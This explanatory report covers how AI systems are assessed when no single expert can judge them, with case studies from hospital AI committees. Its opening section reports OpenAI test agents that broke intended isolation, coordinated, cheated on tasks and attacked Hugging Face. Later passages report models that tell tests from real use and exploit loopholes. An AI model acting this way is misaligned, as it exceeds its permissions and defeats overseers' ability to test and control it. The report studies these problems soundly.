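# How organisations assess whether an AI system can be trusted when no single expert can

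## Why one expert cannot judge an autonomous AI system

An autonomous AI system, or agent, is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. It uses tools, which may let it search the web, run code, change a database or send a payment. Before a hospital, police force or company uses an agent, somebody has to judge whether it can be trusted. Evaluators, the people and organisations that test a system or check claims about it, do part of this work. The judgement draws on knowledge of machine learning, computer security, law and the field where the agent will work, as well as the experience of the people it will affect. Hardly anyone has all of this knowledge and experience, so organisations have set up committees, review boards, audits and visiting teams to share the work.

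There can be too much evidence for one person to read. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

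The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all once, whereas three people working eight-hour days for six days have a total of 144 hours.

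The investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. METR wrote that these analysis agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check, and Greenblatt wrote in an X post, later quoted by Mother Jones, that their output was often wrong or overconfident. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model as the analysis agents, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled them. However, they judged that without AI help, an investigation like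 theirs would have been infeasible in the time available.

### What the claim of trustworthiness contains

An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it deserves reliance for a stated use. People may rely on it more or less than it deserves. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that scholars use "trustworthiness" to mean both an attribute of the system and a user's perception of it. They reviewed 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics and found that researchers often concentrated on technical attributes such as robustness and paid less attention to the social setting in which a system works.

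The words "for a stated use" matter because the same agent may be fit to draft a letter but not to send one. In an invented example, a clinic wants to know whether an agent can safely renew repeat prescriptions. The agent reads a patient's request and medical record, decides whether the medicine and dose still fit, and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The claim that the agent is safe to use for this task involves at least eight separate claims.

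| Part of the claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The agent reads requests and records correctly, on cases like those the clinic receives | Machine-learning evaluator, with a statistician |
| It does nothing beyond its task, even when the task proves impossible | Researcher who studies the behaviour of AI models |
| Nobody can steer it by planting instructions in a message or a record | Security engineer |
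| Its renewals are medically sound, including for patients with several illnesses | Pharmacist or physician |
| Staff notice a wrong renewal and correct it on an ordinary working day | Human-factors specialist, who studies how people work with machines |
| The use complies with the law on medicines, privacy and liability | Lawyer |
| Patients who write poorly or in another language get equal service | Patients, with a social scientist |
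| The clinic can switch the agent off and carry on | Operations manager |

The whole claim holds only if every part holds, so confidence in the whole cannot exceed confidence in the weakest part and may be much lower. If each of the eight parts has a 95% chance of being true and the parts are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. A pharmacist who carefully checks a thousand doses raises confidence in only one of the eight parts.

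The first two rows also need different tests, one for ability and one for propensity, the tendency to act in a certain way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI systems could fail, draws this distinction, explaining that showing a system can do something gives little information about when it will try. An evaluator who has measured a system's accuracy therefore still knows very little about its restraint.

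The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on advice from experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. It gives a range of people a part in managing AI risk, from model engineers and auditors to end users and affected communities. It adds that specialists often consider an assessment more likely to find risks when it includes independent review and several disciplines. This is professional opinion, and the report describes the evidence on how well risk management works in practice as limited.

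### Four limits, and which of them more people can cure

The table shows that one expert's knowledge is too narrow to assess the whole system. Adding experts can solve this, provided that somebody also combines their findings, because the rows of the table affect each other. For example, a security engineer may ask that a nurse confirm every renewal before it goes out, but a human-factors specialist would expect the nurse to stop reading the confirmations after the first few hundred. Each is right within one row, but only someone who considers both findings can see that the safeguard is likely to fail.

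Suitable people are also scarce. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on independent checks of AI companies. He put the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. Adding experts to a panel may therefore make it less independent.

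A larger team can also review more evidence, in proportion to its size and the time it has, but evaluators lack time. The Decoder reported METR's estimate that fully investigating an incident, down to its causes in training, could take weeks or months. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model GPT-6 Astra before release, but received four and cut the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard among evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days.

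Sampling reduces the amount of reading needed to answer some questions. The investigators at OpenAI drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. A sample of that size is good enough for estimating a large share, but it is nearly useless for finding rare events. If one message in 10,000 reveals something serious, a random hundred has about a 1% chance of containing one. Someone has to search the rest, and at this scale AI agents do the searching. This solves the shortage of readers but raises the question of who checks the agents' reading.

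The third limit is opacity. Engineers do not write out the rules that an AI model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and nobody, including the developer's staff, can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Adding more experts does little to help, because none of them can interpret the numbers without better instruments.

Because models are opaque, evaluators test their behaviour, which works as long as a model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.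 The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied the problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). When it gave two Anthropic models records of ordinary coding tasks, they did little better than chance at telling its test set-up from real use. When the records came from scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, both models could tell the difference if asked. The scenario was therefore probably a bigger clue than the software around it, which is a problem because evaluators cannot leave the scenario out. The institute acknowledged that it had used a limited set of scenarios and had tested no route to harm other than sabotage of safety research.

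An AI system's behaviour also depends on the tools, permissions and instructions that an organisation gives the model, and on the staff who monitor it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) varied the format of the test and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. The size of the gap for one format did not predict the size for another. The paper concluded that tests of a bare model do not accurately describe a model that will work as an agent. The Hugging Face incident is a larger example. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at the same time, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. METR counted all three among the conditions that led the agents to look for ways to cheat and then to organise. An expert who had examined one agent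 on one solvable task would not have observed these conditions or their effects.

Adding more assessors helps only if they can see where the system is used, and they have to reassess it when that setting changes. A clinic that gives its agent a new permission has a new system to assess, even if the model is the same. Knowledge of such changes is spread among the developer, the application builder, the deploying organisation and the users, and so is responsibility. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any of them to account for it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

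When NPR asked evaluators in 2026 how much their tests show, their answers differed in degree. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several agents, because each step adds new sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research found it very difficult to learn much from results beyond the settings of the test. But he thought findings can still be very meaningful, such as strong evidence that current AI systems that cheat on a task are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considered test results among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. These views are compatible because a test can support a definite statement about a specific setting. Problems arise when a buyer or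 a minister reads it as a statement about the system in general.

### Knowledge that no single person holds

When no one can check the whole of an AI agent, it is unclear whether anyone can know that it is safe. The philosopher John Hardwig raised the same question about science in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). In his example, A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that B may rationally believe the claim, even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, assess it or fully understand it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would become.

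B's reasons, however, concern A's training and diligence, and add nothing to the case for p. A chain of such reliance must therefore end with someone who has the evidence for p. B can ask a third expert whether A is reliable, but this only makes the chain longer.

Hardwig's example is a physics paper from 1983 on charmed particles, a kind that decays almost at once. It had 99 authors. They and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps 50 more on gathering data, then divided into five groups, went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and isolated 47 that mattered. Many of the authors did not know how a given number in the paper had come about. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. He reduces such cases to a scheme of five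 people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, o is true.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and that if n and o are both true, p is true.
- E knows that D knows p.

None of the five people in Hardwig's example has all the evidence for the proposition p. Hardwig suggests that either D and E know p at second hand, without having the evidence, or the five know p as a community although no member does, and he leaves the reader to choose between these views.

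D is the most instructive figure for assessing an AI agent. Let n be the pharmacist's finding that the renewals are sound, o the finding that nobody can hijack the agent, and p the conclusion that the agent is safe to use. D needs to know that n and o are true and that together they are enough to establish p. No specialist supplies that second piece of knowledge, which amounts to knowing that the table has the right rows. An organisation can collect eight excellent specialist findings without having anyone who knows this.

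AI evaluation is also currently weaker than the comparison with physics suggests. Hardwig observes that bias matters less among peers, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect whoever is biased. An outside evaluator of an unreleased model may have no peers with the same access. OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face incident and closed it to research, so the investigators could not query it, and a second team could not have either. Hardwig also says the chain must end in someone who did the inquiry and whom the others have good reason to believe. For many details, METR's chain ended in an analysis agent that the investigators had found to be unreliable. They checked what they could by hand and marked the rest as less certain. On Hardwig's terms that was the right response, because they reported the weakness along with the finding.

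A hospital director or a minister is even further removed, in the position of E, and may face experts who disagree. Hardwig (1991) called trust in experts "at least partially blind". Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that it need not be, because a novice who cannot judge the experts' reasons may still have reasons for thinking one expert better placed than another. He lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

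In 2026, a non-expert deciding which AI evaluators to trust has more of some kinds of evidence than others. The experts' arguments are the hardest to use because most of the premises are technical. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other instead. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though a polished speaker can fake it. This method requires published detail, and the reports that companies issue with new models often give little detail about how testers reached their results. Credentials carry limited weight because the field has no settled standards of practice.

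How much agreement among a panel of evaluators adds to one expert's judgment depends on how independent their errors are. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes; a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Evaluators who all ran the same benchmark are in a similar position.

When evaluators disclose their interests, an outsider can weigh them without knowing anything about machine learning. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free computing credit and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the published text. It also stated that, while drafting the report, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from letting investigators in.

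Track records would be the best guide of the five, but they barely exist yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that a developer build one by simulating real use before release, predicting how often the model will misbehave, and later comparing the prediction with what users encounter. A layperson can follow this comparison without understanding the simulation. The method is weakest for agents, because a faithful simulation has to reproduce the outside systems that an agent reads and changes.

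### When one specialist is enough

One expert can judge some software that uses AI. If a program sorts incoming invoices by supplier but cannot pay or delete them, an experienced bookkeeper can mark its answers right or wrong. The bookkeeper does not need to understand the model, because a few hundred marked examples will show how often it errs, and a colleague can undo each error.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises psychologists' research on when a single expert's judgement deserves confidence. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found in 2009 that expert intuition is sound where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. James Shanteau had similarly concluded in 1992 that experts do best on problems they can break into parts and check against firm standards, with regular feedback. Philip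 Tetlock showed in 2005 that expertise tends to break down where such conditions are missing, as in long-range political forecasting. A bookkeeper meets the conditions for sound judgement, but nobody has had long practice, with feedback, at judging an agent that plans its own steps in a changing setting, because these systems are new and their makers replace them within months.

Goldfarb and colleagues also show that AI analysts can do well on a narrow question. They had experts label news answers for political neutrality and tuned an automated judge to reproduce the labels. The experts agreed with each other at 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Forum AI, the company behind the work, is promoting its own method, so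 others need to confirm the figures. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, no expert had labelled correct answers in advance, and the analysis agents had to decide for themselves what was worth finding.

One expert can judge a narrow tool, such as a bookkeeper checking an invoice program, if the tool has one kind of output, known right answers and reversible errors. This may no longer be true once a manager lets the program make payments. Whether a tool is still narrow depends on its permissions and how people use it, and the bookkeeper may be the wrong person to assess those.

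### Three ways to share the judgement

Organisations that cannot rely on one specialist have responded in three ways, which they often combine. Some form a joint panel, in which people from several fields examine the system together and agree on one finding, as hospital committees do with clinical AI. The pharmacist can object to the security engineer's proposal on the spot, so a panel is well suited to dangers that no single field covers. However, it is slow, and its members may talk each other into a shared mistake.

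Other organisations divide the assessment into specialist questions and give each to a different evaluator, who has separate access and gives a separate answer. OpenAI has done this with four outside research organisations. This approach handles a large volume of work better and lets each evaluator examine its question in depth. But nobody is obviously in the position of Hardwig's D, who joins the answers together. Unless somebody is given that task, the public receives several partial findings and has to work out for itself whether they fit together.

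The remaining response is to check the system in successive layers. The developer tests its own system, an outside evaluator tests it again or examines the developer's tests, an auditor or a public authority reviews the evaluator's work, and the organisation that uses the system monitors it in operation. Later checkers can catch what earlier ones missed, as long as they do more than reread the same evidence. Monitoring also partly compensates for the system's opacity, because it records what the system does outside tests. However, the checkers at each layer may do less because they count on the others.

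## Hospital committees that approve clinical AI

Some hospitals have a joint panel that decides which AI tools may influence patient care. Hospitals already had similar panels, such as tumour boards, in which surgeons, radiologists and oncologists plan a cancer patient's treatment together. But an AI committee's decision about one tool may affect tens of thousands of patients. The published accounts mostly concern tools that predict something, such as a patient's risk of a fall, and that leave a doctor or nurse to decide what to do next.

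### What a doctor at the bedside cannot see

A doctor who reads a risk score knows the patient but cannot see on the screen what the model learned from. In *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, Hujber reports an example from Michael Cary, a Duke University nursing professor who studies bias in clinical algorithms. Some algorithms have used patients' past healthcare spending to measure how ill they are. People with poor access to care spend less, so these algorithms may rate them as healthier than they are. A doctor cannot detect this fault from one low score, because finding it requires comparing many patients from different groups.

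The vendor can also change the model without changing what users see on screen. According to *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a new version, a new device or a shift in the patient population may invalidate earlier tests, so a hospital should keep its own record of the version it runs. *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* describes how record-system vendors build their algorithms as opaque, and argues that a vendor's reassurance is no substitute for oversight.

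Doctors learn about a tool's errors from their own cases, which are few. They notice false alarms, but a patient the tool fails to flag looks like any other until the illness becomes obvious. Published trials do not make up for this, because results vary between hospitals. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a single-centre trial in which doctors missed 6.1% of stomach tumours and precancerous growths with AI assistance and 27.3% without it. A later trial with 29,514 participants in 24 hospitals found such growths in 1.42% of patients examined with AI and 1.25% of those examined without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

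### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, built a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their health record. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

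Researchers applied Epic's sepsis model to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. The model missed 1,709 cases, or 67%. It scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76 to 83%.

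Doctors could have noticed the false alarms, but counting the missed cases required someone to review the records of every patient, including those who had triggered no alert.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) describes how a model at the University of Michigan Hospital began to raise spurious alerts in the spring of 2020, after covid-19 changed the mix of patients. An individual doctor could have ignored the alerts, but only the hospital's AI committee could stop them for everyone, which it did by taking the model out of use.

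Epic has since changed the model, so the 2021 figures describe an old version. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Another Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra and colleagues, found that much of the original model's apparent accuracy came from signs that staff already suspected sepsis, such as antibiotic orders. When the researchers counted only the scores produced before staff ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, the model did about as well as guessing.

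Since January 2025, US federal rules have required companies that sell certified record systems to give hospitals details of the training data and testing behind the predictive tools they supply. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* points out that a hospital can enforce such duties when it buys a tool, before any patient is exposed to it. In December 2025, however, the US health department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement.

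### Duke's checkpoints

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, started adding models to its oversight programme in January 2021. Becker's Hospital Review reported the committee's creation and Michigan's finding on sepsis in *Duke works to create AI algorithmic oversight*. In 2022, Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues wrote in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that many clinical models had no monitoring plan that could detect a safety problem. Duke was managing 52 models at the time.

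Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* requires staff to begin by registering every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. The rule covers both machine-learning models and simple formulas that doctors derived from experience, so a team cannot avoid review by arguing that its tool is not AI.

Eric Poon, a physician and Duke's chief health information officer, leads the committee. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* (the initials stand for Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support) lists the other members. There are three subcommittees:

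- The regulatory subcommittee's chairs are a lawyer, a specialist in regulatory affairs and the director of the board that reviews research on human subjects.
- A biostatistician and a physician who directs data science for women's health chair the evaluation subcommittee.
- Two physicians who specialise in information systems chair the subcommittee on implementation and monitoring.

The main committee also has members from nursing, surgery and innovation, including Cary. The list names no patient and no computer-security specialist.

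Duke divides a tool's life into four phases: model development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment. During silent evaluation, the tool runs on current patients' data, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. During effectiveness evaluation, some clinicians use it and the team measures what changes. Checkpoints separate the phases. Duke's draft forms from May 2024, written for a shorter "fast-track" version of the process, list the evidence a team may offer at each checkpoint.

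Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024) covers a tool's results on past records. The team defines a "baseline truth" to compare the tool's output with, and clinicians check a small, representative group of patients, for instance by reading their charts. The team also estimates the harm from false positives, false negatives and hallucinations (false statements that an AI model makes up), diagrams how the tool will change the work, and justifies the score at which staff should act. For a tool from outside Duke, the team adds published evidence and a plan for local testing.

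At the next checkpoint, the evidence comes from patients the team followed forward in time. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) also lists training materials, a fact sheet for users and a monitoring plan. The plan sets out what to measure, how often, and when to update or retire the tool. Agreeing on grounds for retirement is easier before launch, when nobody depends on the tool yet.

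Once the tool is in use, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) calls for a report on its performance, its effect on care and how far staff have adopted it. The team also documents changes to the tool's inputs, interface or recommended threshold.

Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the programme, told Hujber that "if the tool creates more risk than benefit, we do not move forward". The figure of 52 covers only models under management, so it does not show how often the programme decides not to proceed. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy across nine applications at another large health system. It uses "retirement" for tools that are no longer needed and treats removal because of errors separately. A single refusal is little evidence of how strict a committee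 is, since teams may drop weak tools before the committee reviews them.

Outside critics have found monitoring the least developed part of Duke's process. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper that proposes automated monitoring, classifies Duke's approach as periodic human review with no specified method for detecting drift, the change in data or performance that can make a tool less accurate over time. That comparison favours the paper's own system, and Duke asks each team for metrics and a schedule on its later forms. Still, a tool can go wrong between reviews, as Michigan's did within weeks. Many published frameworks offer less than Duke's. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, of which only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

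### The sepsis model before a committee like Duke's

The Michigan studies show several faults in Epic's original sepsis model that a committee with Duke's mix of members could have found in a review.

| Fault | Evidence that would reveal it | Member best placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The score relied partly on doctors' own orders for antibiotics | List of the model's inputs and definition of baseline truth | Physician who treats sepsis |
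| The model missed two thirds of cases | Test on the hospital's past records | Biostatistician |
| Seven of every eight flagged patients did not have sepsis | Diagram of who responds to each alert | Nursing leader |
| The vendor's accuracy figures did not hold locally | Vendor's documents, with a contract that allows local testing | Lawyer and regulatory specialist |
| Covid-19 set off spurious alerts | Monitoring reports | Physicians on the monitoring subcommittee |
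| Accuracy might differ between groups of patients | Results for each group | Equity researcher |

The members would also have needed each other's knowledge. A biostatistician who tested the model on scores from the whole hospital stay would have found it fairly accurate, because many of those scores came after treatment had begun. A physician could have explained that a warning is useless once the team has ordered a blood culture, and the biostatistician could then have left out the later scores. A joint panel has this advantage over separate reports only if the physician sees the test design before the results are final.

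A more recent Epic tool drafts replies to patients' messages. Duke researchers compared clinicians' feedback with automated measures and found that the drafts did well on tone and readability but were sometimes incomplete, according to Duke Health. Clinicians are better able than patients to notice when a fluent reply is incomplete, because patients may not know what is missing.

### Stanford's assessments

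Stanford Health Care in California puts more weight on whether a hospital could make use of an accurate tool. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Alison Callahan, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes its assessments of fairness, usefulness and reliability. Reviewers interview the people affected to find conflicts of values, use simulations to estimate the tool's benefit, project its costs and check whether the hospital's computer systems can run it. They then recommend how to introduce and monitor it. *DEPLOYR* describes software that lets Stanford run researchers' models silently in its live record system, for the same purpose as Duke's silent phase.

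The simulation assumes that benefit depends on the model's output, the rule for acting on it and the staff available to act. At Michigan, the sepsis model flagged about 22 hospital stays a day, fewer than three of which involved sepsis. If a response team had time for ten flagged patients a day and chose them at random, it would find about one case. A hospital that looked only at the model's accuracy would not know this. The hospital might do better to hire another nurse or raise the threshold than to buy a slightly more accurate model.

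Callahan and colleagues report on six tools assessed at Stanford, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation. The sample is small, but it suggests that the assessment is more than a formality.

In *Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning* (2022), Jonathan Lu, Amelia Sattler and colleagues audited two models that Stanford could use to identify patients who should discuss their wishes for care near the end of life. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. Both models missed more cases among Hispanic men whose records listed their race as "Other". At the same rate, auditing Duke's 52 models once would take about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and every significant update would add to that total.

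### National guidance and what hospitals do

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It has seven parts: governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* notes that the guidance emphasises multidisciplinary teams and matching the effort to the risk. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not have to follow it to keep their accreditation.

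Its proposal for reporting safety events addresses a problem that no single committee can solve. A fault that affects one patient in 50,000 may appear once in a hospital and look like bad luck, but confidential reports from a hundred hospitals could reveal a pattern. An earlier draft checklist from CHAI (2024) also separates the roles of reporting and reviewing evidence, so that a team does not approve its own work.

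Surveys show that local testing has become common, though far from universal. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals. In 2023, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. The US health department later published figures for 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Among users, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 79% said they evaluated it after introducing it. The two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, which can count either a thorough audit or a brief check as an evaluation.

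Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test their models locally. In the 2024 figures, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. HealthLeaders reports that some hospitals lack the time or resources for more layers of governance, and many give the work to existing committees. These hospitals may have to rely most on the vendor's claims and be least able to check them. Duke is offering technical help to clinics and hospitals in underserved communities, but the United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and DIHI (2026), the annual report of Duke's innovation institute, puts the first group at five health systems.

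### When the tool acts on its own

A hospital committee that can assess a risk score may not be able to assess an AI agent. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants distinguished between AI that supports a decision and AI that organises work. They expected agents to reduce routine paperwork and improve coordination, but also to create new work for staff, who would have to monitor the agents, check their actions and deal with exceptions. The participants were volunteers and mostly described expectations rather than experience, so a committee can use their answers to identify what to check, but not to estimate how often problems occur.

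The first difficulty for a process like Duke's is deciding which agents need a full review. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* recommends sorting tools by risk and lets scheduling software proceed without full committee review. That is reasonable for a program that fills gaps in a calendar, but an agent that arranges appointments and referrals, one of the uses Mache and colleagues mention, may in effect decide which patient waits. The committee would have to sort agents by what their permissions allow them to do, because it can learn little from a label such as "administrative".

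Agents are also harder to test than risk scores. A sepsis score is right or wrong about one patient, but an agent that renews prescriptions may have several acceptable sequences of steps, and the final prescription can be correct even if an earlier step was unsafe. Silent evaluation works poorly because the agent's early actions affect what happens later. If the hospital blocks its message to a patient, the patient never replies. The team must either simulate patients and pharmacies or let the agent act under close supervision. Both take more staff time than checking charts.

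Duke's forms also include a question about what clinicians will do with each output, which implies that a person will review the output before it affects the patient. Much of the research is based on the same assumption. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 11 of which concerned administrative work and documentation. In all 11, a person reviewed and signed off the AI's output. The studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested either, so a committee reviewing an agent that acts without sign-off has little evidence to use.

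Duke's registry, monitoring plan and agreed grounds for retiring a system are at least as useful for an agent as for a model that produces a score. The committee would need to treat an agent with a new permission as a new version, review the system more often and add a computer-security specialist to test for planted instructions.

### Who is responsible for what

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* divides duties among the developer, the hospital and the clinician. The developer may supply technical documents and updates. The hospital remains responsible for authorising the tool locally and overseeing it, and its committee approves the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses and the route for reporting incidents. A named clinical owner answers for the tool within the hospital. The clinician who uses it decides what to do for each patient.

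*Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes accountability for medical AI as spread among parties with different expertise, goals and understandings of professional duty. For example, a developer may blame a missed case on the hospital's threshold, and the hospital may reply that the doctor should have examined the patient.

Clinicians object that they still bear the blame. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. One theme Mache and colleagues drew from their interviews was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". This can be unfair. A nurse at Michigan who dismissed every alert from the sepsis model would have been right about seven in eight flagged patients, but could still be blamed for the eighth, even though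 the hospital had chosen both the model and the threshold.

It makes sense to leave clinicians some responsibility, because they see the patient and can reject advice that does not fit. But it is fair to hold them responsible only for what they had the information and time to check. When a committee approves a tool, it can make that limit explicit by recording which error rates it accepted, what it expects staff to check and how many minutes it has allowed for the task. If an AI agent then renews forty prescriptions while a doctor has time to read five, the record will show that the hospital accepted the other thirty-five without a doctor's check. The record does not settle legal liability, but it makes it harder to blame the doctor for the committee's decision.

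## An interdisciplinary team examines an emergency-call system in Copenhagen

The committees at Duke and Stanford review tools for their own hospitals. About thirty people from several countries and professions examined a tool that Copenhagen's emergency medical service was already using. They followed Z-Inspection, a method for assessing an AI system against the European Union's ethics guidelines. Roberto Zicari, a professor at Arcada University of Applied Sciences in Helsinki, led the team, which could advise the service but had no power to stop the tool. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) explains how the team reached its findings.

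### A program that listens for cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest, each minute without chest compressions cuts the chance of survival by about 10%, and after 15 minutes it is close to zero. The patient is unconscious, so the caller is always a bystander, and the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what the bystander says. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, Copenhagen's dispatchers correctly identify about 75% of cardiac arrests. The roughly 65 dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, but arrests make up only about 1% of calls, and each dispatcher hears 10 to 20 a year.

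The service hired a start-up, Corti, to build a program that would recognise more cardiac arrests, and sooner. Corti trained it on recordings of emergency calls from 2014. One model turns the conversation into text, and another looks for patterns in the questions and answers. The estimated probability of an arrest rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and rises again if the caller then mentions blue lips. The program updates its estimate every second and alerts the dispatcher once the estimate passes a set threshold, but it never indicates that an arrest is unlikely.

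An earlier version also used background sounds. Some patients' gasping breaths are a strong sign of cardiac arrest, but passing buses and scraping chairs sound similar and caused many false alarms. The service and Corti decided that the program should use only the words.

### The trial of the alerts

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the alerts helped. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, the program analysed live calls. It flagged a possible cardiac arrest in 5,242 of them, and each time a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers excluded calls in which Denmark's cardiac arrest register showed no arrest, as well as some smaller groups, such as calls where someone had already begun compressions. In the remaining 654 calls, they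 compared those where the dispatcher was shown the alert with those where it was hidden.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
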